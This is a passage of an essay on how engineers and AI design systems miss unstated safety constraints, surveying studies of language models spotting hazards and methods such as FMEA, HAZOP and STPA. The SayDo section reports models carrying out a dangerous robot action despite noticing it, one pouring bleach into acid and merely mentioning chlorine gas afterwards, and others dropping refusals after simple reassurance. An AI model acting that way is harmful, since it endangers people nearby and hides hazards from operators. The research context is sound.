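Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain most of these omissions. When the researchers turned the same safety facts into quiz questions, every model they quizzed scored above 80%. They also returned to cases that Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano had missed, gave the models the relevant safety rule and asked whether anything in the scene broke it. The models then found the problem in 68% to 93% of these cases.

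Both checks were rather easy, though, because every quiz statement was true and every scene broke the rule. A model that tended to agree therefore had an advantage, although it still had to give a correct explanation. The results support the view that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it unprompted. They don't show that a model detected the danger and left it out.

GPT-4.1 nano found a given risk in an image about 30% of the time, but over 32 runs it found 87.5% of the risks at least once. A company could run the same design past a model many times and collect every hazard it flags, although somebody would have to sort out the false alarms.

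In *When Helpers Become Hazards*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) test a situation closer to a design request, because the user asks for help with something other than safety. One user sends a photograph and asks whether a potted plant makes the room look better. The plant sits on an air conditioner, whose vibration could make it fall on someone. A model gets credit only if it points out the danger and explains it, and a bare refusal counts as a failure.

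Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of 18 models, gave a proper warning in 57.2% of the dangerous cases, and the average was about 31%. Nearly all the models did well on the harmless questions, so excessive caution was not their main problem. Some of the dangerous questions ask whether there is any problem, which makes them easier than a brief that never mentions safety. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures probably understate what newer ones can do.

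*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six much newer models on eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each instruction was harmless, but something in the scene made it dangerous to carry out. For example, a robot might be told to pour leftovers into a waste beaker when one leftover was bleach and the beaker held acid. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when asked in a chat what an imagined robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The three models with publicly available weights accounted for the increase, and the three closed models showed no measurable change.

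In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. This figure includes warnings that appeared only in the model's reasoning, so the operator didn't always see them. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid produces chlorine gas, but decided to pour anyway and mention the gas in its final report.

A warning that late is useless to someone standing next to the beaker, but it could still be in time for a machine design, because the final report normally arrives before anyone builds the machine. However, in 32% of the unsafe episodes where the model controlled a robot step by step, it never mentioned the hazard.

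When a model refused, a scripted operator pressed it to comply, and 74% of the reversals came after the first simple reassurance. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never reversed a refusal. Alt suggests that robots need rules for what an override must contain, such as an acknowledgement of the specific hazard. This is a narrower version of the proposal to help only users who understand, and it would be easier to apply. For instance, an engineer might have to write "this machine raises explosive dust" before the system released the drawings.

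Eleven tasks, all with one type of arm, are a small sample. The two GPT models also left between 19% and 28% of the harmless control tasks unfinished, often because they stopped to ask where to pour the liquid.

There is some evidence on whether noticing problems keeps pace with ability, as Wentworth demands it should. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested models on 12,279 robot planning tasks. Among 18 open models, planning ability ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose sharply with size, while safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57%. Three proprietary reasoning models reached 71% to 81%. Safety awareness therefore doesn't automatically improve with size, but the proprietary results suggest that developers can improve it.

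No published experiment seems to have measured whether a model that designs a machine warns of a hazard missing from the brief. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra written descriptions of 12 parts and assemblies. All 12 designs met the listed requirements, yet some had gaps or missing mechanical connections that the list didn't cover. The study assesses geometry, function and how easily an engineer can edit the CAD model, but not warnings.

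In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose a measure that could fill this gap. It would measure how far an AI agent's actions depart from what a reasonable person would have taken the user's request to mean. They describe one kind of failure that fits the floating machine well, in which an agent achieves the right result but damages everything nearby. The essay offers no data and concerns software agents that book flights or buy tickets.

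Their standard would need some adjustment for machines. The comparison should be with a competent mining engineer, because a reasonable person who has never been down a mine might not think of coal dust either. Schneier and Raghavan also warn that an agent could get a perfect score by refusing to act or by asking the user too many questions. Warnings can have the same drawback, because a report that lists 200 possible hazards may technically disclose the dust explosion on a page that nobody reads.

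## How missing constraints are found

Engineers can find missing constraints even when the design system gives no warning. They use hazard analysis, a set of procedures for listing the ways a machine could hurt someone. Any hazard on the list that the specification doesn't cover points to a missing constraint. Engineers can start from a ready-made list, the machine's parts, what flows through it, or the accidents they want to avoid, and this choice largely determines which hazards they overlook.

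### Checklists

With a checklist, engineers go through known hazards one at a time and decide whether each applies to their machine. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) mentions two such lists in international standards, one for machinery in general and one for industrial robots. It finds the general standard's procedures too generic for the problems robots raise.

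Checklists take little effort to use, and they preserve what people learned from earlier accidents. An entry about gaps that can trap a finger would be enough to protect the clamp's users. But a checklist is less reliable for a machine that combines two technologies. A list for coal cutters would cover dust from the cutting head but probably not dust raised by an air cushion, because coal cutters don't have one. A list for hovercraft would cover the cushion but not coal, so an engineer could work carefully through both lists and still miss the dust cloud.

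A general machinery list will probably have an entry for dust, but the engineer still has to interpret it. An engineer who asks whether the air cushion gives off dust may well answer no, because the fan blows only air and the dust was already on the floor.

### Going through the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the machine's parts. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a bottom-up approach, in which engineers consider how each component can fail and predict the consequences. They usually record the results in a table. For the floating machine, it might begin like this:

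| Part | How it fails | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fan motor | Stops | The cushion collapses and the machine skids to a halt |
| Fan bearing | Overheats | A hot surface can start a fire |
| Skirt | Tears on one side | The machine tilts and scrapes the floor |
| Methane monitor | Reads too low | The machine keeps running in dangerous gas |

Each row is useful, but none covers the dust cloud, because the cloud can form without anything failing. With the fan at its rated power and the skirt intact, air leaves at 128 m/s as designed and lifts the coal dust. The table does list a hot bearing, which could ignite the cloud.

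In Dobbe's account, Leveson's first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a better bearing would make the floating machine more reliable, but the machine would then raise dust for more hours each year.

Some engineers use a broader version of FMEA that also lists the unwanted effects of parts working normally. They could find the dust problem by including a row for the fan disturbing the floor. But somebody would have to think of that row unaided, because listing the ways a fan can break doesn't lead to it.

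### Going through the flows

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry, where a team of engineers works through a plant pipe by pipe. For each flow, the team states the intended condition and combines it with a fixed set of guide words, such as "more" or "none", to identify possible deviations. It then looks for each deviation's causes, its consequences and anything that already protects people from it.

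The intention for the floating machine's air could be "2.8 m³/s of clean air passes under the skirt and out over the floor". A team might then fill in the following table:

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | No air reaches the cushion | The machine drops, and skids if it is moving |
| More | Too much air | The machine rides higher and uses more power than rolling |
| Less | Too little air | The skirt drags on the rock |
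| Reverse | The fan sucks air out of the cushion | Suction holds the machine down and draws dust into the fan |
| As well as | The air carries coal dust, methane or both | The roadway fills with a mixture that can explode |
| Part of | Air reaches only one side | The machine tilts and scrapes the floor |
| Other than | The fan draws in air that has already passed the coal face | The machine recirculates methane |

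The team finds the dust by using the HAZOP guide word "as well as" to consider what else the air could carry. Someone has to suggest the possibilities, and to a coal miner the obvious ones are dust and methane. The team missed the dust with FMEA because that method starts from failed parts, and air can pick up dust while every part works.

The result still depends on who takes part. A team of fan specialists might answer "moisture" and stop there. A team whose diagram ends at the edge of the skirt may not consider what the air does after it escapes, which is when it starts to cause problems.

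HAZOP is also slow. A machine with 20 flows, four properties per flow and seven guide words gives 560 prompts. At three minutes per prompt, the team needs 28 hours. Engineers also tend to consider one deviation at a time, so they can miss the combined danger of dust and methane.

### Working back from accidents

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which builds on Leveson's work, runs in the opposite direction to FMEA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that harm can arise among components that each work "as designed". Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, set out its four steps, which would go roughly as follows for the floating machine:

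1. The team lists losses, such as the death of a miner, and then the hazards that could lead to them, such as an explosive mixture in the roadway. It turns each hazard round into a constraint: the machine must not create an explosive mixture.
2. The team draws the control structure, which shows who or what enforces each constraint. Here, that could include the operator, the software that runs the fan, the methane monitor and the mine's ventilation staff.
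3. For each command, the team considers whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short. Leveson calls the dangerous cases unsafe control actions.
4. The team works out how each unsafe control action could come about, and changes the controls.

Running the fan over dry coal dust raises a cloud, and if the software stops the fan while the machine is travelling, the machine drops and skids. If methane builds up during travel, keeping the fan on raises more dust, but switching it off can make sparks. Both choices are dangerous, so no rule for the fan alone can make the machine safe. The engineers have to change the machine, perhaps by adding wheels that come down before the air cushion collapses.

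The fourth step would show why the software starts the fan over dust. Two of Dobbe's four conditions for safe control are that the controller can find out the state of the system and that it has a model of the process it controls. The floating machine's software meets neither condition for dust, because it has no dust sensor and represents nothing about the floor except its height.

STPA can miss constraints too. If the team lists deaths from explosions as a loss but forgets lung disease, it may never consider the far lower dust limits that protect people's lungs. Hazards that don't involve a command, such as a magnesium fan blade striking rusty steel, are also easy to miss. An engineer doing FMEA would be more likely to catch this one, because the blade would have its own row in the analysis.

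The methods are hard to compare by the number of hazards found because an FMEA row describes a failed part, a HAZOP row a deviation, and an STPA row a command. A torn skirt could appear once in the FMEA table, three times in the HAZOP table and not at all in the STPA table. The results also depend on who does the analysis. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes) for the same system. It would be fairer to plant known hazards in a design and count how many each team finds.

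### Language models as hazard analysts

All these methods involve filling in long tables, which language models do quickly and cheaply. Hong and colleagues argue in their position paper that developers of everyday software should use models to make STPA affordable. GPT-4o helped them analyze an app that recommends hiking trails, listing 20 groups of people the app could affect, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. The hazard step took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They then merged similar hazards, with a person supervising, which left 50.

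One of the 50 hazards is that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. The team says it wouldn't have anticipated this without such a systematic analysis. But it didn't include this hazard, which could kill someone, among the three it chose to develop safeguards for. It chose poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent, some of which are missing features more than hazards.

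The example is good evidence that a model can produce a broad list. Hong and colleagues didn't compare the list with an expert's, so the example doesn't show how accurate or complete it is. They warn against relying too much on the model, and want developers to judge severity, decide what matters and think beyond its suggestions.

Tests against experts are less encouraging. In an early case study, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an emergency braking system and to electricity demand management. They concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention. In a later study that Siddique cites, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 proposed.

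Language models have had similar trouble with HAZOP. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested four leading models, and according to Siddique only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid, so an engineer would have to discard most of them. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another system-based method on their own, and found weaknesses in both models' work.

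Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, with models completing STPA tasks at high accuracy. They used real analyses that engineers and researchers had built, so people may already have done the hardest part, deciding what the system is and what could go wrong.

The largest recent test comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) collects 3,000 cases from workshops where certified safety engineers analysed a single malfunction, a car that drives forward when it shouldn't. The cases vary the road, weather, speeds and people nearby. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, had to describe the accident, the harm and the people at risk, then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily the driver could avoid it. A standard table converts these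 ratings into a safety class from A to D, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

The models usually identified the right people, but the best score for matching the engineers' chain of events from the situation to the accident was only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the safety classes, the best model scored 0.261 out of 1, with each class counted equally. A few simple rules about speed, distance and visibility did better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

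The models often did worse when asked to write out their reasoning first. They rated 41.0% of the cases in classes A to C as QM, up from 14.9%. In class C, the most dangerous class in the data, the figure rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. An engineer who trusted those ratings would have left out safety requirements that the certified engineers considered necessary.

Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out details that affect the danger. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road that runs into a vehicle 33 m ahead. The model described a straight road and mentioned neither the slope nor the distance. This example may be a little unfair to the model, since the paper's summary of the scenario doesn't mention a slope either. The models were also scored on agreement with the engineers' answers, so a model that described a real accident the engineers had overlooked would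 have lost marks, even though people looking for missing constraints need to find such accidents.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios, and concluded that current models are far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four models to look for failures that experts might have missed in a system for planning radiotherapy. Some suggestions may be wrong, but checking one takes an expert only a few minutes and could prevent an injury.

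### Reviewing an AI-written analysis

Many companies would probably have the model write the hazard analysis and an engineer check it. Siddique argues that this can leave a company worse off than if the engineer had worked alone. The engineer tends to adopt the model's categories, spends most of the time checking listed hazards instead of looking for others, and starts to doubt any hazard the model didn't mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time for the review.

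Siddique puts this into a formula. Suppose the model finds a share m of the hazards and an engineer working alone finds a share h. If reviewing the model's list reduces the engineer's ability to a fraction a of its usual level, together they find

m + (1 − m) × a × h.

In his example, m is 0.65 and h is 0.85. He multiplies four assumed effects to get a = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10, so he estimates that the engineer and the model together find only 68% of the hazards. That estimate rises to 90% if the engineer makes a list first and then asks the model for additions.

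Siddique says he chose these numbers for illustration and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The conclusion depends heavily on them. With the same values of m and h, checking the model's list would do no harm if the engineer kept about two thirds of their usual ability. But asking engineers to write their own list first takes little effort and is a sensible precaution even if the real effect is much smaller than he assumes.

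The software around the model can also create hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a hazard analysis tool of this kind. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, reports emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered machine description that steers the analysis.

TRADESAFE, a US seller of workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades in September 2026. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (October 2026) reports that 36% of those surveyed had seen an AI-written safety document with an error, such as an outdated requirement or a missing step, and 20% had seen something go wrong in connection with such an error.

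Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) lists near misses as the most common outcome, reported by 11% of workers, while 7% reported minor injuries and 3% serious ones. Among company leaders, 74% said someone independently reviewed AI-written documents before use, compared with 23% of safety professionals.

These figures may point to a real problem, but they don't measure it reliably. TRADESAFE sells equipment to companies that worry about safety, so it benefits from alarming results. The workers answered from memory, and the articles don't mention anyone inspecting the documents or confirming that an error caused an injury. Several workers may have described the same event. The articles also give no comparable figure for documents written by people, which contain outdated requirements and missing steps too. The survey covers documents such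 as emergency instructions and hazard assessments, not designs for new machines.

### Simulated people who look for accidents

Engineers can also have a computer search for accidents. Huck and colleagues put a simulated person into simulated robot workplaces and rewarded the search program for getting that person hurt. At each step, the person could stop, walk forward or turn, while standing upright or bending, which gave 36 combinations. A sequence had eight steps of 0.2 seconds each, so there were 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences, far too many to simulate.

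The program therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries some sequences at random and then concentrates on those that scored well. It counted a situation as unsafe if

d = 0 and F > F_max,

where d is the distance between person and robot, F is the estimated force of a collision, and F_max is the published limit for the part of the body involved. Sequences that ended close to a fast-moving robot lost fewer points than those that ended far away, which drew the search towards danger.

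People who hadn't helped develop the method built six workplaces, each with one deliberate flaw. In one, a pressure mat stopped the robot when a worker stepped on it, but the mat covered only the front of the cell, so a worker could walk round it and reach in behind the fence. In another, the robot slowed outside its cell to keep any collision gentle, but its speed limit didn't account for the weight of the workpiece it carried.

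Huck and colleagues ran the guided search ten times in each workplace, with up to 320 sequences per run. It found the flaw in 59 of 60 runs, and missed it once after settling on a collision too mild to count as unsafe. A purely random search found the flaw in 53 of 60 runs, so most of these flaws weren't especially well hidden. The guided search was faster, though, averaging 69 attempts in a workplace with two robots, compared with 174 for the random search.

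The method helps find omitted constraints because one general criterion can expose many specific gaps. For example, the search needed only the limit on collision force to show that the mat was too narrow, so nobody had to specify how wide the mat should be.

The search can't find a harm that the criterion or the simulator leaves out. If engineers ran it on the floating machine with the same limit on collision force, the simulated miner would learn to step in front of the machine, but walking through explosive dust wouldn't affect the score. Adding dust to the simulator wouldn't help unless someone who already knew about the hazard also added a dust limit to the criterion. Each sequence also covers only 1.6 seconds, while dust can build up over weeks.

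Huck and colleagues left out component failures because they consider them well covered by methods such as a version of FMEA. They also have a person replay each accident to decide whether it is realistic, since their simplified model counts contact with a robot that is moving away as an accident. They stress that the search can show that a workplace is unsafe but not that it is safe, which they say is true of all existing methods.

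### Tests that record more than pass or fail

A physical prototype is subject to all the laws of physics, including those left out of the simulator, so it can reveal missing constraints if engineers measure the relevant effects. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks the machine against its specification, from validation, which checks the specification against what people need. A pass/fail test of the listed requirements is verification, so a machine that violates only an unlisted requirement will still pass.

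Engineers who build equipment that has to work the first time, such as spacecraft instruments, compare test results with their models' predictions. They shake a device, heat it, cool it and put it in a vacuum, recording many measurements each time. A device can meet every requirement and still behave in a way the models didn't predict, which means the engineers have misunderstood something.

Suppose the floating machine passes its test if it travels at 2.5 m/s on less than 49 kW, the power it would need to roll. It uses 44 kW and passes. But the engineers had predicted 39 kW, and their instruments are accurate to about 1 kW. The surprise, measured in units of that uncertainty, is

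(44 − 39) ÷ 1 = 5,

which is far too large to blame on the instruments. When the engineers look for the cause, they find that coal dust is clogging the fan's air filter.

This could happen quickly. If the fan draws in air containing 50 g/m³ of dust, 140 g of dust reaches it every second. Even if the filter catches only 1% of that, it collects 84 g a minute. The engineers would then discover the dust from a power reading, although nobody had installed a dust sensor.

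Engineers are more likely to notice unexpected results when they measure more widely, as Schafrik's team found when it put instruments downwind of its scrubber. They also need to write down their predictions before the test, because otherwise they can easily believe afterward that they had expected a result such as 44 kW.

The conditions of the test matter too. On a clean workshop floor, the floating machine would raise no dust and the fan might use exactly 39 kW. Testing it on coal dust could cause an explosion. The engineers could spread limestone dust instead and measure how much of it rises. That would understate the danger slightly, because limestone dust is harder to lift.

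Even a perfect test of this kind reveals only what the engineers got wrong about the machine, so it misses behaviour that they predicted correctly but didn't recognise as harmful. To see the problem with the clamp that traps fingers, for example, somebody has to use it or at least imagine using it.

### Estimating how many hazards remain

Engineers also want to know how many hazards they have not found. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many are marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish in the lake.

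Two teams can do the same with hazards. Suppose they analyse the machine separately. The first finds 20 hazards and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team has found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards, its 15 imply a total of 30. In general, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number in common. Between them, the teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five remain.

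With numbers this small, chance has a large effect on the estimate. Even if the teams are independent, a standard approximation gives a range for the total from 25, the number the teams have already found, to about 36. The estimate also depends on which hazards the teams treat as the same. Hong and colleagues cut their list from 1,159 to 50 by merging similar entries, and two teams that merged entries differently could get quite different overlaps from the same findings. The estimate also covers only the number of hazards, not their severity, so the remaining five could all be minor or could include the dust explosion.

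Shared blind spots are a more serious problem because they make the estimate too low. Suppose the machine really has 50 hazards. Ten are obvious and both teams find them. Of the other 40, the first team finds a quarter and the second an eighth. On average, the teams then find 20 and 15 hazards, much as before, with about 11 in common. The formula gives a total of about 27, which would leave only three to find, but 26 remain. The search looks nearly complete because the obvious hazards make the overlap large.

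Siddique's formulas show how much shared blind spots can matter. In one example with illustrative numbers, three engineers and a language model analyse a system separately. Each engineer finds 85% of the hazards and the model finds 65%. If their misses were independent, all four would miss only about 0.1% of the hazards. With the shared blind spots he assumes, that rises to 12%.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team uses FMEA and the other uses STPA, they may find few of the same hazards simply because the methods suit different kinds of hazard. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate because it encourages people to keep looking.

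Two teams that use the same language model aren't independent, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose both start with the same list of 12 hazards from the model. The first team adds eight of its own and the second adds three, none of them the same. The teams again have 20 and 15 hazards, now with 12 in common, so the formula gives a total of 25, only two more than the 23 they have found. But all 12 shared hazards came from the model, and the teams' own additions don't overlap at all, which suggests that there may be many more to find.

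## How to write safety requirements into the specification

A list of hazards affects a machine's design only once someone turns the hazards into requirements that the design system can check. The National Academies describe the usual process, in which engineers identify the hazards, judge how likely and how severe each one is, and choose measures against them. They then write down what the machine must achieve and how they will test it, and design the machine only after that. An automated system can propose a design within hours, so a company may be tempted to skip the earlier steps.

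### From a hazard to a test

The floating mining machine raises dust from the floor. An optimiser cannot use the requirement "the machine must be safe in dusty conditions", because no number in the simulation corresponds to it. "The skirt must not leak" is easy to check but too narrow, since the system could design a machine that has no skirt but still raises dust with a cooling fan pointed at the floor. A better requirement states the harm and leaves the design open: "the machine must not create an explosive mixture of dust and methane anywhere in the roadway".

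Engineers then need a numerical limit for airborne dust. They could start from the 60 g/m³ at which coal dust exploded in the experimental mine. If the air also contains 2% methane, twice the US limit at a working face, the rule of thumb for mixtures lowers that figure to 60 × (1 − 2/5) = 36 g/m³. Dust clouds are uneven and some dust is unusually fine, so the engineers might divide by four and set the limit at 9 g/m³. Dividing by four is a judgement, and another team might divide by two or ten.

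The requirement must also state where the limit applies and over what period. A cloud of 60 g/m³ that lasts two seconds averages 2 g/m³ over a minute, so a limit on the one-minute average would allow it. This limit should apply at every point in the roadway and in every second.

Floor dust also damages lungs, so the specification needs a separate line for this. The US limit on respirable dust, 1.5 mg/m³, doesn't cover explosions, even though it looks much stricter, because it is an average over a shift. A miner who breathed clean air the rest of the time could stand in the floating machine's dust cloud for a minute without exceeding the limit, and the dust could explode in far less time.

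If the simulator doesn't model dust, engineers can limit air speed instead. Air starts to lift coal dust at about 4.0 m/s, so they could require that the machine move no air faster than 2 m/s within 5 cm of the floor. This would rule out a machine that floats on an air cushion. To keep the air leaving the cushion to 2 m/s, the pressure inside could be no more than ½ × 1.2 × 2² = 2.4 Pa, and a 20-tonne machine would need a cushion of about 82,000 m², larger than ten football pitches.

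Air speed is only a stand-in for dust, though. A machine with tracks could meet the air speed limit and still throw up dust as it drives. The dust limit covers every way of raising dust but is harder to simulate, so it makes sense to include both limits.

Engineers can test both limits by running a prototype over limestone dust and measuring the dust and air speed around it. They need to measure both because air at 4.5 m/s lifts coal dust but not limestone dust, so a machine that blows air at that speed would pass a dust-only test and still raise clouds of dust in a coal mine. They should also run the test in still air, because some mines ventilate the coal face at about 8 m/s, and wind that fast would hide the machine's own effect.

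### The states of the machine

A machine can meet the dust limit while it travels and break it while it does something else. For the floating machine, the specification should cover at least six states:

| State | How the machine could raise dust |
|---|---|
| Start-up | The skirt lies unevenly, and air bursts out on one side |
| Travel | Jets leave all round the edge |
| Cutting | The machine rests on the floor, but air that cools its motors still blows across the dust |
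| Maintenance | A mechanic runs the fan while the machine is on jacks |
| Power loss | The cushion collapses and pushes out its air at once |
| Foreseeable misuse | A miner uses the fan to blow dust off the roadway |

The last row needs a limit, because people can misuse a machine in endless ways. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), which reproduces the European Commission's 2021 proposal for new machinery rules, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use not intended in the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This definition surely covers using a powerful fan as a broom.

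For the optimiser, all six rows become a single constraint on air speed:

g(x) = max v(x, s, e) − 2 ≤ 0,

where v is the fastest air near the floor, in metres per second, and the maximum covers every state s and every condition e, such as the slope of the floor. The maximum matters. If the formula used an average, the system could make up for a violent start-up with gentle travel.

Covering every state takes a lot of computing. Six states, three kinds of floor and two roadway heights make 36 simulations. At two hours each, as for the stent, one candidate would take three days and 15 would take 45 days. Engineers can save time by simulating only the worst state for most candidates and running the full set on the finalists. They have to check whether a different state has become the worst, because the search will improve the design's performance in the state it is scored on.

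The specification can also require the machine to detect conditions it isn't meant for. The National Academies recommend that a system ideally detect when it is outside its operating domain and not run there. For example, the floating machine could have a moisture sensor that keeps its fan off over dry dust. If the detector relies on machine learning, such as a camera used to detect whether the floor is wet, it will sometimes be wrong, so the specification should also state its error rate.

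### The assumptions behind a limit

The limit of 9 g/m³ depends on a particular type of coal and on methane staying below 2%. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a survey of methods for designing safe systems and arguing that they are safe, recommends contracts as a practical way to put such assumptions into a specification. A contract pairs an assumption about the machine's surroundings with a promise about the machine. Here, the promise could be that the machine keeps the dust below 9 g/m³, on the assumption that methane stays below 2% and the ventilation alone raises no dust.

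If the assumption is false, the contract's guarantee does not apply. In a roadway that contains 3% methane, a machine can create an explosive mixture throughout the roadway without breaching the contract. For each assumption, the specification should record where it came from, who checks it in the mine, and what the operator does if it fails. Otherwise an assumption can go out of date unnoticed, as happened with the dust sizes assumed in the American rock dust rule.

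It also helps to write down why a limit exists. An optimiser can't use the reason, but a language-model agent can, and so can an engineer who is considering removing the limit five years later. An agent that reads only "air speed near the floor below 2 m/s" may add a rotating brush to clean the tracks. If the specification also explains that the limit is there to keep coal dust on the floor, the agent has at least some chance of noticing that the brush would stir the dust up.

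### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing and reducing risks from machinery, puts safety measures in a fixed order. Designers first try to remove the hazard or reduce it through the design itself, which the standard calls inherently safe design. They then use guards and other protective devices against whatever remains, and rely on warnings and instructions last. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), similarly describes protective measures that eliminate a risk or, if that isn't possible, reduce it.

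Wheels would replace the floating machine's jets. A water spray that wets the floor ahead of the machine would be a safeguard, and a sign could tell the operator not to float over dry dust. Suppose the wheels add 6 to the cost of each tonne, the spray adds 2 and the sign adds almost nothing. If the specification allows any of the three as a way to deal with dust, the optimiser will choose the sign. The order in ISO 12100 runs roughly from the most expensive measure to the cheapest here, so an optimiser that minimises only cost will tend to favour the measures in reverse order.

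To prevent this, engineers can write the dust constraint so that it applies to the bare machine, with the spray off and the operator ignoring the sign. The optimiser then has to change the design to meet the constraint. If it finds no acceptable design, the engineers can run a second search in which safeguards count towards meeting it.

That second search should credit a safeguard only if the simulation includes its faults. A spray that works 99% of the time leaves 20 dry hours in a 2,000-hour working year. If the spray always works in the simulation, the optimiser will count those 20 hours as zero and may choose a cheaper spray that blocks more often. The list of states should therefore include "spray blocked".

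The search should not score a design higher for including warnings. People can add them to the finished design for risks that neither the design nor its safeguards could remove.

The order has limits because designers can't remove some hazards without removing the machine's function. Cutting coal makes dust, for example, so the designers of a coal cutter have to rely on sprays and scrubbers. A change that removes one hazard can also add another. Wheels might grind the coal on the floor into finer dust, which explodes more easily. After each change, the engineers have to go back to the hazard list.

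### Limits and penalties

Suppose an optimiser is choosing between two designs for a mining machine. Design A costs 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident each year. Design B costs 130 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the optimiser minimises only cost, it will pick A.

A penalty term adds the probability p to the cost, multiplied by a weight w, so the score becomes cost + w × p. The choice then depends on the weight:

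| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 110.0 | 130.1 | A |
| 30,303 | 130.3 | 130.3 | Tie |
| 50,000 | 150.0 | 130.5 | B |

The tie comes from setting 100 + 0.001w equal to 130 + 0.00001w, which gives w ≈ 30,300.

The weight puts a price on each fatal accident. If costs are in thousands of euros a year, a weight of 10,000 values each fatal accident at €10 million, and B scores better only if that value is above about €30.3 million. An engineer who enters 10,000 because it looks large may not realise they have set a price.

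A hard risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year excludes A whatever the machines cost, so the system returns B. The limit still excludes A when prices change, but a penalty may not. If B's cost rises to 160, the penalty weight at which A and B tie moves to about 60,600, so a weight of 50,000 selects A instead of B. The company could then switch to the more dangerous machine because steel got more expensive, even though no one changed the specification. Penalties are better suited to harms that people would trade for money, such as extra wear on the floor.

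The hard limit in this example applies to a probability, whereas the dust limit applies to a physical quantity. Limits on probability are useful when no machine can meet a physical limit in every imaginable condition. The requirement h(x, e) ≤ 0 for every e then becomes

P(h(x, e) > 0) ≤ δ,

where δ is the chance of a breach that people are prepared to accept. This is a weaker promise. As Gleirscher and Kugele explain, it is generally easier to show that bad events are far apart on average than to show that they never happen.

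Small probabilities are also hard to check. To be 95% confident from operating experience alone that a machine kills someone less than once in 10,000 years of operation, a company would need about 30,000 machine-years without a death. Simulation doesn't help much if each run takes two hours. In 15 runs, an event that occurs once in 1,000 runs would not appear 98.5% of the time. In practice, the probability comes from a model of how accidents happen, which includes only the accidents that somebody thought of.

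An optimiser makes errors in these estimates more dangerous. If 100 designs are all as risky as A, and the estimate is at least ten times too low for one design in 20, about five designs will appear to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. The optimiser will return the cheapest of them. A separate estimate for that design, made with a different method, would catch many of these errors.

The limit also needs a unit. At 1 in 10,000 a year for each machine, a fleet of 500 machines would have an average of one fatal accident over 20 years. That accident might kill one miner, or it might kill 29, as the explosion at Upper Big Branch did. A specification for a machine that could cause an explosion should therefore have a separate, lower limit for accidents that kill many people.

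### When no design passes

Hard limits can exclude every design. If the company demands a chance of 1 in a million, neither A nor B passes. The software may then report a failure or return the design that comes closest to the limit, and a hurried user might not notice which it did.

If the search finds nothing, the company still learns that none of the designs it searched can do the job at the required level of safety. Problems arise if someone quietly loosens a limit until a design passes. It is safer for the program to report which limits conflict and the smallest relaxation that would allow a design. A named person can then decide whether to relax a limit, search a wider range of machines or build nothing.

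A specification should include a minimum output as well as safety limits, because a machine that never switches on raises no dust and meets every safety constraint. Gleirscher and Kugele cite the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's distinction between properties that rule out something bad and properties that guarantee something good will eventually happen, and a specification needs both kinds.

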